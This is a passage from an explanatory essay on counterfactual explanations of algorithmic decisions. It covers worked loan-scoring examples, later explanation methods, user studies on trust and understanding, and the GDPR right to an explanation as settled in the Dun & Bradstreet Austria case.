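When distances are weighted by the MADs, the closest counterfactual is an income of £45,000, at a distance of 15 / 10 = 1.5. Without the weights, the search would choose a debt of −£2,000, which is impossible. If the lender stops debt from going below zero, the closest unweighted counterfactual is no debt and six years at the address, at a distance of 4 + 4 = 8.

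Every row describes the same model accurately, so the applicant's explanation depends on how the lender chose to measure distance. Changing the units alone can change the explanation. If the lender recorded income in tens of thousands of pounds, the extra £15,000 would count as only 1.5, and even the unweighted search would select it.

The example also shows why using the L1 norm tends to change few variables. Raising income by one MAD adds 0.4 to the score, reducing debt by one MAD adds 0.2, and adding one MAD of years at the address adds 0.15. These rates stay the same however large the change, so changing income alone gives the smallest total change. If the search instead minimised the sum of the squared MAD-weighted changes, the first small change to each variable would add almost nothing to the total, and the search would alter all three. It would arrive at an income of about £40,800,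 a debt of about £2,900 and 3.2 years at the address, which would be much more awkward to tell an applicant.

The result also depends on λ. If λ is 1, the penalty for missing the pass mark is so small that the best solution leaves the applicant's data unchanged. If λ is 10, the search returns an income of £41,875 and a score of 1.375, which still fails. If λ is 100, it returns an income of about £44,700 and a score just under 1.49. The income approaches £45,000 as λ grows, but Russell warns that very large values of λ make the search unstable. For linear formulas like this one, Russell makes passing a strict condition and uses standard software to find the closest values that meet it.

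### Adversarial perturbations

Computer scientists had already developed search techniques for almost the same problem, creating adversarial perturbations. These are small changes to an input that cause an algorithm to misclassify it. In one well-known case, researchers made a model turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle. Wachter and colleagues call such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name" and recommend borrowing the search techniques to find counterfactual explanations.

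Wachter and colleagues note that attacks on image classifiers usually change a great many pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, whereas an applicant needs to hear about a few changes large enough to understand. The altered images also seem to fall just outside the range of real images, so they do not represent a possible world in any useful sense. Wachter and colleagues thought researchers would have to solve this problem before anyone could rely on counterfactuals to explain decisions about images.

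Freiesleben distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples mainly by whether the model makes a mistake. A perfect model would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, since a somewhat different applicant might rightly receive a different decision. Closeness to the original input also matters, though less. An attack can succeed with a larger change than necessary, but an unnecessary change makes an explanation misleading. If a lender told a woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned more and been a man, when the higher income alone was enough, she would wrongly conclude that her gender had counted against her.

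A counterfactual can also be an adversarial example. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has. "With two more pets, you would have got the loan" is true of that model. It would be useless as financial advice, but it would give the applicant or a regulator a good reason to question the model.

The overlap depends on the methods. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent. A lender therefore cannot assume that a search produces sensible explanations just because its designers intended it to.

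### Law-school grades

Wachter and colleagues first tried their method on data about American law students, which they chose partly because models trained on it are typically biased against black students. They trained a small neural network to predict students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam. Even this network had 941 weights, by their count.

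The counterfactuals for five students describe what would have led the network to predict an average first-year grade for each of them. Two of the students had above-average predictions, so their counterfactuals describe what would have lowered their predicted grades.

The search initially treated race as an ordinary number, with 0 for white and 1 for black, and produced meaningless values such as 0.3 and −0.4. To avoid this, Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, then kept the closer result. This approach is practical only when there are few such variables. Russell estimates that it would take about four million runs on a credit dataset released by FICO.

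They compared three ways of measuring distance:

- **Squared differences without weights:** The search mainly changed grade averages, which vary over a much smaller range than exam scores. It proposed a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another.
- **Squared differences adjusted for each variable's spread:** The grade averages were now realistic, but the search changed both the grade average and the exam score of every student.
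- **The L1 norm with MADs:** The grade averages stayed the same, and the search changed only exam scores and, for two students, race.

With the third measure, a white student with an LSAT score of 18.3 would have needed 34.9. A black student with a score of 28.0 would have needed 33.5 and would also have had to be white. The other black student's explanation was similar, while none of the three white students' explanations mentioned race.

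The explanations for the black students are evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race, but Wachter and colleagues point out that the white students' explanations don't rule out an effect of race on their predictions. Russell attributes the difference between the two groups' explanations to the small share of black students in the data, 6 per cent. This made a change of race count as a very large distance under the formula, so changing the exam score was usually a shorter route. With a slightly less biased model, the search might never have changed anyone's race.

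Russell later looked for more counterfactuals for the same five students, using a simpler model trained on the same data. The search found more than one for only two of them, both white. For each of these two, one counterfactual changed only their race, which lowered their predicted grade from above average to below average.

Russell also corrects a flaw in the original formula. The MAD of a yes-or-no variable is always zero, because at least half the people share the more common value. The formula can't divide by zero, so Russell substitutes a measure based on the standard deviation.

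### Diabetes risk

The other demonstration uses a network that estimates diabetes risk for Native American women of Pima heritage. Its eight inputs include age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. Wachter and colleagues asked what input values would have given each woman a risk score of 0.5, keeping every variable within the range found in the training data.

The explanations were again short. One woman would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3, and another if hers had been 169.5. A third explanation changed both insulin and blood glucose, so the L1 norm encourages explanations with a single change but does not guarantee them.

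These sentences leave out the women's actual measurements. Unless a woman already knows her insulin level, she cannot tell whether 154.3 is above or below it. The loan sentence gives both incomes, so it doesn't have this problem.

A patient could also easily mistake such a sentence for medical advice. The sentence means the network would have returned a different score, not that changing her insulin level would alter her chance of developing diabetes. Wachter and colleagues accept that doctors choosing a treatment may need counterfactuals from an accurate causal model.

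Both demonstrations show that a search can produce a sentence or two describing a network's behaviour, but neither involved asking students or patients whether the sentences helped them.

### What later methods add

Most later methods still look for the closest input that gets a different decision. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), they differ mainly in how they define closeness. Many also try to give people a choice of explanations, avoid unrealistic combinations of inputs, or limit the number of changes.

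Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, since an applicant may be unable to act on the closest one. They suggested finding these by running searches from different starting points. Russell notes that this fails for a linear formula, because every search ends at the same place. Russell instead proposes finding one counterfactual, forbidding the changes it made and searching again. In the loan example, forbidding any change to income would produce the explanation with no debt and six years at the address.

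Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, search for a set of counterfactuals at once. Their method, DiCE, minimises the average penalty for missing the desired outcome plus the average distance from the applicant, minus a bonus for diversity. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the bonus is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². It is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

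In the loan example, one counterfactual might be an income of £45,000 and the other an income of £35,000 with no debt. They differ by one MAD of income and two MADs of debt. DiCE averages the differences over the three inputs, so D is 1 and the bonus is 0.75. The second counterfactual gives the applicant more choice but requires a larger change, with a distance of 2.5 from their actual data compared with 1.5 for the first.

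Mothilal and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested DiCE on four datasets. On data from the lender LendingClub, DiCE's sets of ten counterfactuals were up to eleven times as diverse in their numerical inputs as those from simpler methods, but further from the original applicants. Diverse counterfactuals can also reveal more about the model. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, DiCE's counterfactuals showed that a model the researchers had trained would have recommended bail if the defendant had been white, or if the charge had been a misdemeanour instead of a felony.

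DiCE also changes the penalty. The original formula penalises a score above the target as much as one below it, even though a lender would approve an applicant who scored above it. DiCE stops penalising a score once it is safely past the threshold. It then undoes small numerical changes one at a time, as long as the decision stays favourable, which leaves fewer changes to explain. Users can also rule out changes, for example by setting a maximum income.

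Even so, a search that treats inputs as independent can suggest that someone gain a university degree and become younger. To avoid this, some newer methods use a second model to estimate how common each combination of inputs is in the data, and prefer combinations that are common among people who got the desired result. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) reports that realistic counterfactuals are often less diverse, especially when strong relationships between the variables rule out many changes. Its method, DANCE, produced the most realistic counterfactuals of the methods the paper compared.

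Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 methods on 18 datasets under the same conditions, and no method was best at everything. Wachter and colleagues' original method was among those that found the closest counterfactuals, but these could be unusual combinations of inputs. DiCE was among the methods that changed the fewest variables. Two methods that model the data, PPCEF and CCHVAE, almost always achieved the desired outcome with realistic inputs. Running times ranged from under a second for the original method to more than 470 seconds for the slowest.

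The original method did better at explaining models that predict a quantity instead of a category. It produced more realistic counterfactuals than the one alternative tested and was about nine times as fast. Its age alone is therefore not a reason to reject it, but a lender would need to check that its counterfactuals describe plausible applicants.

Other work tries to guarantee that a counterfactual is the closest one. Khouna, Emine and Ferry warn in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) that approximate searches can greatly overstate how much a person would have to change, and may give some people much worse explanations than others. They study exact searches for models that combine many decision trees. Such a model divides the possible inputs into regions at fixed thresholds, so software can search for the nearest region with a different decision instead of adjusting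 the input in small steps.

Better scores on these measures do not necessarily mean better explanations. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that studies introducing a new method generally show it doing better on selected measures, many of which conflict. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. They compared the ratings with seven standard measures, including the number of variables changed and the distance from the original input.

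Across all 85 explanations, only one measure had a statistically significant correlation with overall ratings, and the correlation was modest, at 0.31. This measure is how much closer the altered input is to examples of its new category than to examples of any other. People tended to prefer fewer and smaller changes in explanations of whether a mushroom was edible, but more comprehensive explanations of obesity levels. The study had only 25 to 30 explanations per topic, so it could have missed weaker relationships. None of the participants was rating a decision about their own life.

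## The case for explaining decisions without opening the model

Wachter and colleagues devised their search method to support a policy proposal that organisations explain automated decisions by giving people counterfactuals, even where the law does not require it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* bases this proposal on the view that an explanation is a way to help someone act, so its content should depend on what that person wants to do.

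An applicant who is refused a loan might want to understand why, find grounds for contesting the refusal, or learn what to change to get a loan later. Wachter and colleagues accept that explanations can have other aims, but they chose these three because they were looking at the decision from the applicant's side.

They argue that none of these aims depends on knowing the model's internal logic. An applicant can learn that the refusal depended on a recorded income of £30,000 without learning how the model combined income with everything else. If the applicant really earns £50,000, that is enough to object. Without this explanation, the applicant might have to check tens of thousands of stored items to find the one mistake that mattered. If the recorded income is correct but the applicant expects a pay rise, they can judge whether it is worth applying again.

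### Why they would leave the model closed

Wachter and colleagues also doubt that opening a complex model would help most applicants. Some neural networks have more than ten million parameters, while people can hold about seven items in working memory. They conclude it is unclear whether anyone could give the public a meaningful account of such a model's logic, and warn that a law demanding one might prohibit many standard methods. Busuioc would accept that result when the stakes are high. The point about memory is also weaker than it looks, because a good summary might still be useful to people who can't take in every parameter.

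They also object to summaries like those LIME produces, which describe how a model behaves near one applicant's data. They compare the problem to directing a driver who wants to go north. Pointing north is good enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back, and the best advice may be to ignore the compass and head for the motorway.

To show the same thing with a model, they drew a curve relating a score to a single input and fitted straight lines to it over narrower and wider ranges. They then used each line to estimate which input would lower the score to −10. One line gave an input of −2.5, where the true score was 91.5. Another gave about 0.9, which was at a local peak of the curve. A counterfactual search gave the correct answer, 2.15. They drew this curve to illustrate the problem, so it is not evidence of how often straight-line summaries mislead real applicants.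 They also acknowledge that a counterfactual would not help someone who wanted to know the slope.

Wachter and colleagues also argue that software can compute counterfactuals for many standard models, and that the lender does not have to reveal its code, its weights or anyone else's data. They think this makes counterfactuals less likely than full disclosure to expose trade secrets or help people game the system, as long as there is a reasonable limit on how many each person can get.

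That limit matters most for simple models. Suppose the applicant in the earlier loan example received three counterfactuals: an income of £45,000, an income of £35,000 with no debt, and no debt with six years at the same address. If the applicant guessed that the score was a weighted sum, they could work out that £1,000 of debt cancels out £2,500 of income, and that a year at the address is worth £1,250 of income. These are the relative weights in the lender's formula. Three counterfactuals would reveal far less about a neural network.

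### Explanations for every decision

European data protection law reserves its main safeguards on automated decisions for those that are made without human involvement and have legal or similarly significant effects. Wachter and colleagues point out that people also want to understand, contest and change other decisions. They therefore propose "unconditional" counterfactual explanations, which an organisation would provide regardless of whether the decision was favourable, whether a human took part, or how serious the effects were. For an approved loan applicant, the explanation would describe what would have led to a refusal.

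They are less clear about whether people would have to ask for an explanation. They say in their introduction that organisations should give these explanations for both positive and negative decisions, but in their conclusion that organisations should give them whenever someone requests one. The difference could matter a great deal, because a person who does not suspect a mistake has little reason to ask.

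Lenders update their models, so a lender would have to compute the counterfactual when it made the decision or keep a copy of the model it used. Wachter and colleagues prefer an automated system, perhaps one that also lets independent auditors request counterfactuals directly. They leave open who would pay for such a system.

### How this differs from Busuioc's demand

Wachter and colleagues ask what one person can use, while Busuioc asks what a forum needs to judge. The two questions overlap because the applicant is one of the lender's forums in Bovens's sense. But a regulator would learn nothing about other applicants from the sentence about £45,000, and a court would not learn why the lender considers income at all, or whether the designers could have chosen a fairer rule. Busuioc wants officials to be able to answer questions like these.

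Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals may not be enough where people need to understand how a system works, and they say researchers should keep trying to make models interpretable. They call their proposal an easy first step, so a lender that treats a counterfactual as a complete account of its conduct claims more for the method than they do.

They also accept that a single counterfactual may be too restrictive, so they recommend giving several. This recommendation works against their suggestion to limit the number to protect trade secrets.

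They think that statistical analysis of many decisions is likely to detect systematic discrimination better than any kind of individual explanation, including their own. They cite Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, who found that an algorithm became slightly more racist, and less accurate, when it mainly used inputs that people considered fair. This suggests that officials may not recognise an unfair model by looking at its inputs. The independent testing that Busuioc demands would partly address this problem.

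The two sides therefore disagree more about whether a lender or public body may use a black box than about what to tell the applicant. Busuioc would not allow one for high-stakes decisions, however good the letter to the applicant. Wachter and colleagues would rather give people something useful now than wait for the law and technology to improve.

### Predicting what a model will do

Wachter and colleagues describe counterfactuals as "easily digestible", but little research tested this in the next few years. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, and only 21 per cent of those papers included any testing with users.

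Researchers who do run such tests measure whether people feel well informed, can predict what the model will do, or notice when it is wrong. Success on one of these measures does not guarantee success on the others.

Warren and colleagues asked 127 people to use a simulated app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula with five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the person had a full stomach. Participants predicted the app's verdict on 40 drinkers and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another group read a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". The control group read only that John was over the limit. All three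 groups then predicted 40 more verdicts without seeing the correct answers or any explanations.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group made significantly more correct predictions than the control group, but the difference was fewer than two extra correct answers in 40. The causal group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Half of the drinkers were over the limit, so someone guessing would have been right about half the time, and even the best group did only moderately better.

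With practice, participants got better at predictions that depended on gender or a full stomach, but not at those that depended on weight, time or units of alcohol. This pattern was the same whichever explanation they read, but it may still matter for lending, because income and debt can also take many values.

With a more complicated model, even the small advantage may disappear. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, recruited 236 people online to estimate Dutch house prices with help from a model that used ten inputs. One group received no explanation, and a second received SHAP scores. A third received an ordinary counterfactual, a similar house that the model would have valued at €50,000 less. The fourth received an interval counterfactual, which gave a range of values for each input instead of a single value.

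In the first 20 trials, participants estimated the true price after seeing the model's prediction and, except in the control group, an explanation. Only the interval group made significantly smaller errors than the control group, by about 0.16 standard deviations on the study's adjusted scale. Ordinary counterfactuals reduced errors by about 0.12, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, although they describe intervals as clearly superior. The results suggest that intervals help a little, but they are weaker evidence that intervals help more than ordinary counterfactuals.

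In the next 20 trials, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. No group did significantly better than another. The explanations may have helped people use predictions they were shown, but they did not noticeably help people anticipate new ones.

This may not be a failure by Wachter and colleagues' standards, because they want applicants to understand one decision, and an applicant can know which fact was decisive without being able to predict anyone else's outcome. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of a simulated diabetes app in which explanations that contrasted the app's advice with an alternative helped users identify the decisive factor but not predict the app's advice. A regulator would need to understand how a system decides in general, and these experiments give little reason to think that a series of individual counterfactuals would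 provide that understanding.

### Feeling informed and fairly treated

In the drink-driving experiment, people who read counterfactual explanations were much more satisfied than those who read causal ones, by 0.76 standard deviations, and trusted the app more, by 0.88. But they were not significantly more satisfied or trusting than the control group, which got no explanation. The causal group gave the lowest satisfaction and trust scores, even though it predicted the app's verdicts at least as well as the control group. A lender that used a satisfaction survey to choose between explanations could easily reject one that was just as informative as the one it chose.

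Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied whether explanations make decisions seem fair. They invented cases in which an algorithm refused someone a loan or a promotion, denied them cheap car insurance, moved them off an overbooked flight or froze their bank account. They then tested four styles of explanation:

- **Input influence** listed how much each factor counted for or against the person.
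- **Sensitivity** said how much each factor would have to differ to change the result. This is close to a set of counterfactuals.
- **Case-based** described a similar person from the model's training data.
- **Demographic** gave statistics about people of the same age, gender or occupation.

Some of the 19 people interviewed liked being told what would have changed the result. One participant approved of a lender that would "reject him, but give him alternatives". Another found the exact figures arbitrary and said, "I don't know why the cut-off is like that." This participant was asking for a justification of the cut-off, but a counterfactual shows only where the cut-off is.

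Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments. In one, 325 people each saw a single style of explanation, or none, across 12 cases. The style generally made no significant difference to how fair or deserved they thought the decisions were. In the other, 65 people compared all four styles for the same loan and insurance decisions, and rated case-based explanations worse than sensitivity explanations.

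The published statistics imply that style accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in how fair people considered the loan process when they could compare styles, but only about 3 per cent when each person saw one style. Someone refused by a single lender also sees only one style, so they may not respond much to the choice of style. But they might care more about the explanation than participants who were reading about a stranger.

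People can also feel that they understand an algorithm without learning anything about it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that merely believing an explanation was available gave people this feeling, even if they never read it. This could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. The finding raises a concern about explaining decisions only on request, because most people might never ask, and some would feel better informed just from knowing they could ask.

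A counterfactual can also create false confidence. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a bank customer who learns that her account balance was too low for a loan. The explanation is true of the model, but she takes it as a promise that she will get the loan once she has saved the money. By then she is two years older, and the higher balance is no longer enough.

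Letting people explore counterfactuals for themselves might correct such mistakes, though there is little evidence either way. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants who used interactive counterfactuals reported more trust and better understanding than those who read fixed explanations. These were self-reports, so participants may have felt that they understood more without actually understanding more.

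### Trust

Wachter and colleagues hope that counterfactuals will increase public acceptance of automated decisions, but most of the evidence on acceptance concerns explanations in general. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested people's reactions to a refused visa and to a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the algorithm increased trust more than making it accessible did, and some of the extra trust extended to the human official. The effects were inconsistent across the two situations.

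Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, confirmed that explanations increased trust but found that access to the algorithm also mattered. FORRT's database of replication studies records the outcome for *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* as mixed. Simply publishing an algorithm may therefore affect trust more in some places than in others.

The content of an explanation may not make much difference to trust. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) report two experiments on recommendations a police algorithm gave to members of the public. The second, with 1,005 participants, included explanations that told people exactly what to do to get the service they wanted, much as a counterfactual might. Explanations of any form increased trust. Nieuwenhuizen and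 colleagues suggest that people may simply appreciate a government that makes the effort to explain itself.

In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) surveyed representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six systems used in areas such as finance, health and public services. Adding a non-technical explanation made people modestly more willing to let the systems make decisions. Most of the increase came from warmer attitudes, and a smaller part came from changes in what people believed about the systems.

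If almost any explanation increases trust, higher trust after reading counterfactuals does not show that people understood them. An organisation that mainly wants people to accept its decisions would also have little reason to pay for a better explanation.

More trust in a model is useful only if the model is reliable. At the end of the house-price experiment, participants chose whether to rely on the model or on their own estimate, and accuracy gave them a chance to win a gift card. Those who had received interval counterfactuals chose the model significantly more often than the control group, while those who had received ordinary counterfactuals did not. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house. Relying on the model was usually sensible, because participants tended to make larger errors on their own. But Röber and colleagues did not vary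 the model's accuracy, so they could not tell whether explanations helped people recognise when to distrust it.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

To contest a bad decision, an applicant has to recognise that it is bad, and explanations may not help with this. In the diabetes study that Warren and colleagues review, some participants who read explanations said they understood the app better, but they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

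A much larger experiment tested this with credit decisions. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 adults for *Credit where credit is due*, a study for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. Participants imagined being the applicant in five cases and chose whether to accept or challenge each decision by the lender. Two of the decisions were correct. In the other three, the algorithm had used wrong data, relied too heavily on one factor or ignored a relevant one. The researchers paid participants for correct answers.

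The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation. One listed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants. Another listed only the factors the algorithm had used and their importance. A third combined elements of both, and the last added the exact decision rule. In one case reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the rule was to accept anyone with no debt collection accounts and no late payments in the past 24 months.

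People who saw only the list of data made the best judgements on average. Those who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident in their ability to judge its decisions, but judged them worse on average. Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have made errors harder to spot. It may also have led people to check whether the lender had followed its rule, when they should have asked whether the rule was good.

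None of the groups received a counterfactual, but the results support Wachter and colleagues' doubts about the value of a model's internal logic to applicants. The decision rule was as clear as anything an interpretable model could offer, yet seeing it did not make ordinary people better judges of the decision. The results are not evidence about auditors or courts, who have more time and expertise.

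The full list of data helped people challenge flaws in the algorithm's reasoning, but made them worse at noticing that the lender had used a wrong figure, perhaps because they had more figures to check. A counterfactual that mentions only one or two facts might make a wrong figure easier to notice, if that figure is among them.

A counterfactual explanation would do worse when the algorithm had ignored something relevant. Changing an input that a model ignores never changes its output, so a search for the smallest change that would alter the decision will never select that input. If a lender's model ignored ten years of on-time rent payments, the applicant would hear that a higher income would have been enough, but the explanation would give no sign that the rent payments should have counted.

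## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactuals as explanations that organisations could give without waiting for the law to require them. Earlier in 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had argued that European law did not oblige anyone to explain an individual automated decision. In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that it does. The court also suggested a way to comply that closely resembles a counterfactual.

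### The provisions in dispute

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes without human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Organisations can still automate such a decision if they need to for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

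Article 22 does not mention an explanation, but Recital 71 does. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that introduce an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding by themselves. Articles 13 to 15 add duties to provide information, so the full set looks like this:

| Provision | What the affected person gets | When |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and their expected consequences | When an organisation collects the data, or soon after it gets them from someone else |
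| Article 15 | The same information, and access to their own data | When they ask |
| Article 22 | Human intervention, a chance to give their point of view, and a right to contest the decision | After an automated decision |
| Recital 71 | The safeguards in Article 22, and an explanation of the decision | After an automated decision, but not binding |

### The 2017 dispute

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a particular decision. They argued that the GDPR requires only the general kind. Legislators put the word "explanation" in a recital but left it out of Article 22. Organisations have to provide the information required by Articles 13 and 14 before making a decision, so it can only describe the system. Article 15 uses the same wording as Articles 13 and 14, and they thought it should mean the same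 thing, even though people can make a request under Article 15 after a decision.

On this reading, the lender in the earlier example could tell every applicant that it scores them on income, debt and years at their address, and repeat that sentence to anyone who asked why they had been refused.

The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that this was the wrong way to frame the question. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they argue that the GDPR's rights together require an explanation in practice. A person who does not know why a lender refused them can hardly contest the refusal, so information that does not help them contest it is not "meaningful".

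Selbst and Powles also doubted that explanations of systems and explanations of decisions are separate, because a full description of a model and a person's data are enough to work out that person's result. That is true of the lender's three-input formula, but it is not much help with a neural network, where few applicants could do the calculation.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had the stronger case on what the GDPR's text says, but Selbst and Powles better explained the purpose of the information it requires. Years later, Górski still describes scholars as divided between a limited right to be informed and a full right to an explanation.

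### Credit scores as decisions

Before the Court of Justice settled that question, it had to decide who makes an automated decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The case concerned a score that SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had supplied to a bank. The bureau could say that the bank had made the decision, and the bank could say that it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score. The loan applicant would then have nobody to ask for an explanation.

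The court closed this gap in December 2023 by holding that producing and transmitting a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the score determines whether someone gets a contract (datenschutz notizen, *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*). The duty to explain therefore falls on the company that knows how the score works. This partly solves what Bovens calls the problem of many hands.

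The ruling also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve decisions that simply follow the score. But German courts have differed on whether the affected person must prove how much the score mattered. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth presumed that a company that pays for a bureau's scores relies heavily on them, unless someone proves otherwise. A Munich judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2025) instead required the claimant to show that a particular company's decision was based at least largely on the score. That is difficult to prove because the evidence is in the company's files.

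### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the dispute about explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused to enter into or extend a phone contract worth €10 a month because the customer, identified only as CK, had failed an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), then called Bisnode, had carried out the check.

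CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more. Its disclosures so far included a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

On 23 October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not tell from this how D&B had arrived at her score. It also held that D&B had broken the law by failing to explain the score, or at least by failing to give adequate reasons for withholding the explanation.

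The decision was final and enforceable, but D&B sent CK nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to make D&B comply. According to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court, the city rejected her request on 13 January 2020 because it considered that D&B had already met its obligation.

CK appealed to the Vienna court, which found clear signs that the information D&B had given her was untrue. That information, including the score, suggested that she had very good credit, but the result of the actual credit check was that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

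The Vienna court also had to specify what D&B must do to comply with the 2019 decision. It appointed an expert, who said that D&B should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, to check whether the rest of the information was accurate. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required. The Court of Justice suspended the case until it had decided SCHUFA, then answered on 27 February 2025.

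### A genuine right to an explanation

The judges began with the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", whose translations differ. The Dutch and Portuguese versions emphasise usefulness, the Romanian version relevance, and the Spanish and Polish versions importance. The English and German words can mean both that the information is understandable and that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary.

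The judges reasoned that the main purpose of giving people information about an automated decision is to let them use their rights under Article 22 to give their point of view and contest the result. People cannot fully use those rights without understanding the reasons for the decision. The judges concluded that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process works and the result it produced for them.

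A company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, however complex the process is. It cannot do this merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Even if D&B had supplied the formula on the expert's list, that alone would not have been enough.

In paragraph 62, the judges said the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. Telling an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have got them a loan seems to fit this description.

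Still, a company that sent only that sentence would be taking a risk. The judges offered this form of explanation as one possibility and left CK's case to the Vienna court. They also said people must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and a sentence about income leaves out debt and years at an address. A careful lender would add the full list of data. This might also help applicants. In the experiment by Belton and colleagues, people who saw only a list of the available data were the best judges of the lender's decisions.

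The judges also dealt with the contradiction between D&B's score for CK and the result of the actual credit check. If D&B had withheld the profile it sent to the phone company, CK could obtain it through her ordinary right of access. D&B would also have to explain why the two results differed.

### Trade secrets

D&B also relied on trade secrecy in its defence. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would compromise a company's trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule, because somebody has to weigh the competing interests in each case.

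A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the affected person may see. The authority or court can therefore examine a model that the affected person and the company's competitors cannot see.

Under the European ruling, a company cannot withhold information from a court simply by citing a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin did not have access to Northpointe's method when it ruled on Loomis's sentence. Access helps a forum only if its staff can understand what they receive, which is the other part of Busuioc's concern.

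### What remains of the 2017 argument

The ruling contradicted the main conclusion of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi by holding that people subject to an automated decision have a binding right to an explanation of that decision, not just a general description of the system. The judges agreed that Articles 13 to 15 should be read together, but did not infer that Article 15 covers only what a company could say in advance. They accepted Selbst and Powles's central point that the information must help people exercise their rights.

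Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were correct that a recital does not create a right by itself. The judges relied on Recital 71 to interpret Article 15, which is binding. The 2017 paper was also correct about the scope of the right, which still depends on whether there is an automated decision in the sense of Article 22.

The ruling fits the later proposal for counterfactuals much better. The judges agreed that a company can explain a decision without disclosing its full algorithm, and they also considered what one person can understand and use. But they were thinking mainly of people who want to contest a decision. The ruling doesn't require an explanation to help someone get a better result next time, which was another of the three aims Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell set for counterfactuals.

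### Austria after the ruling

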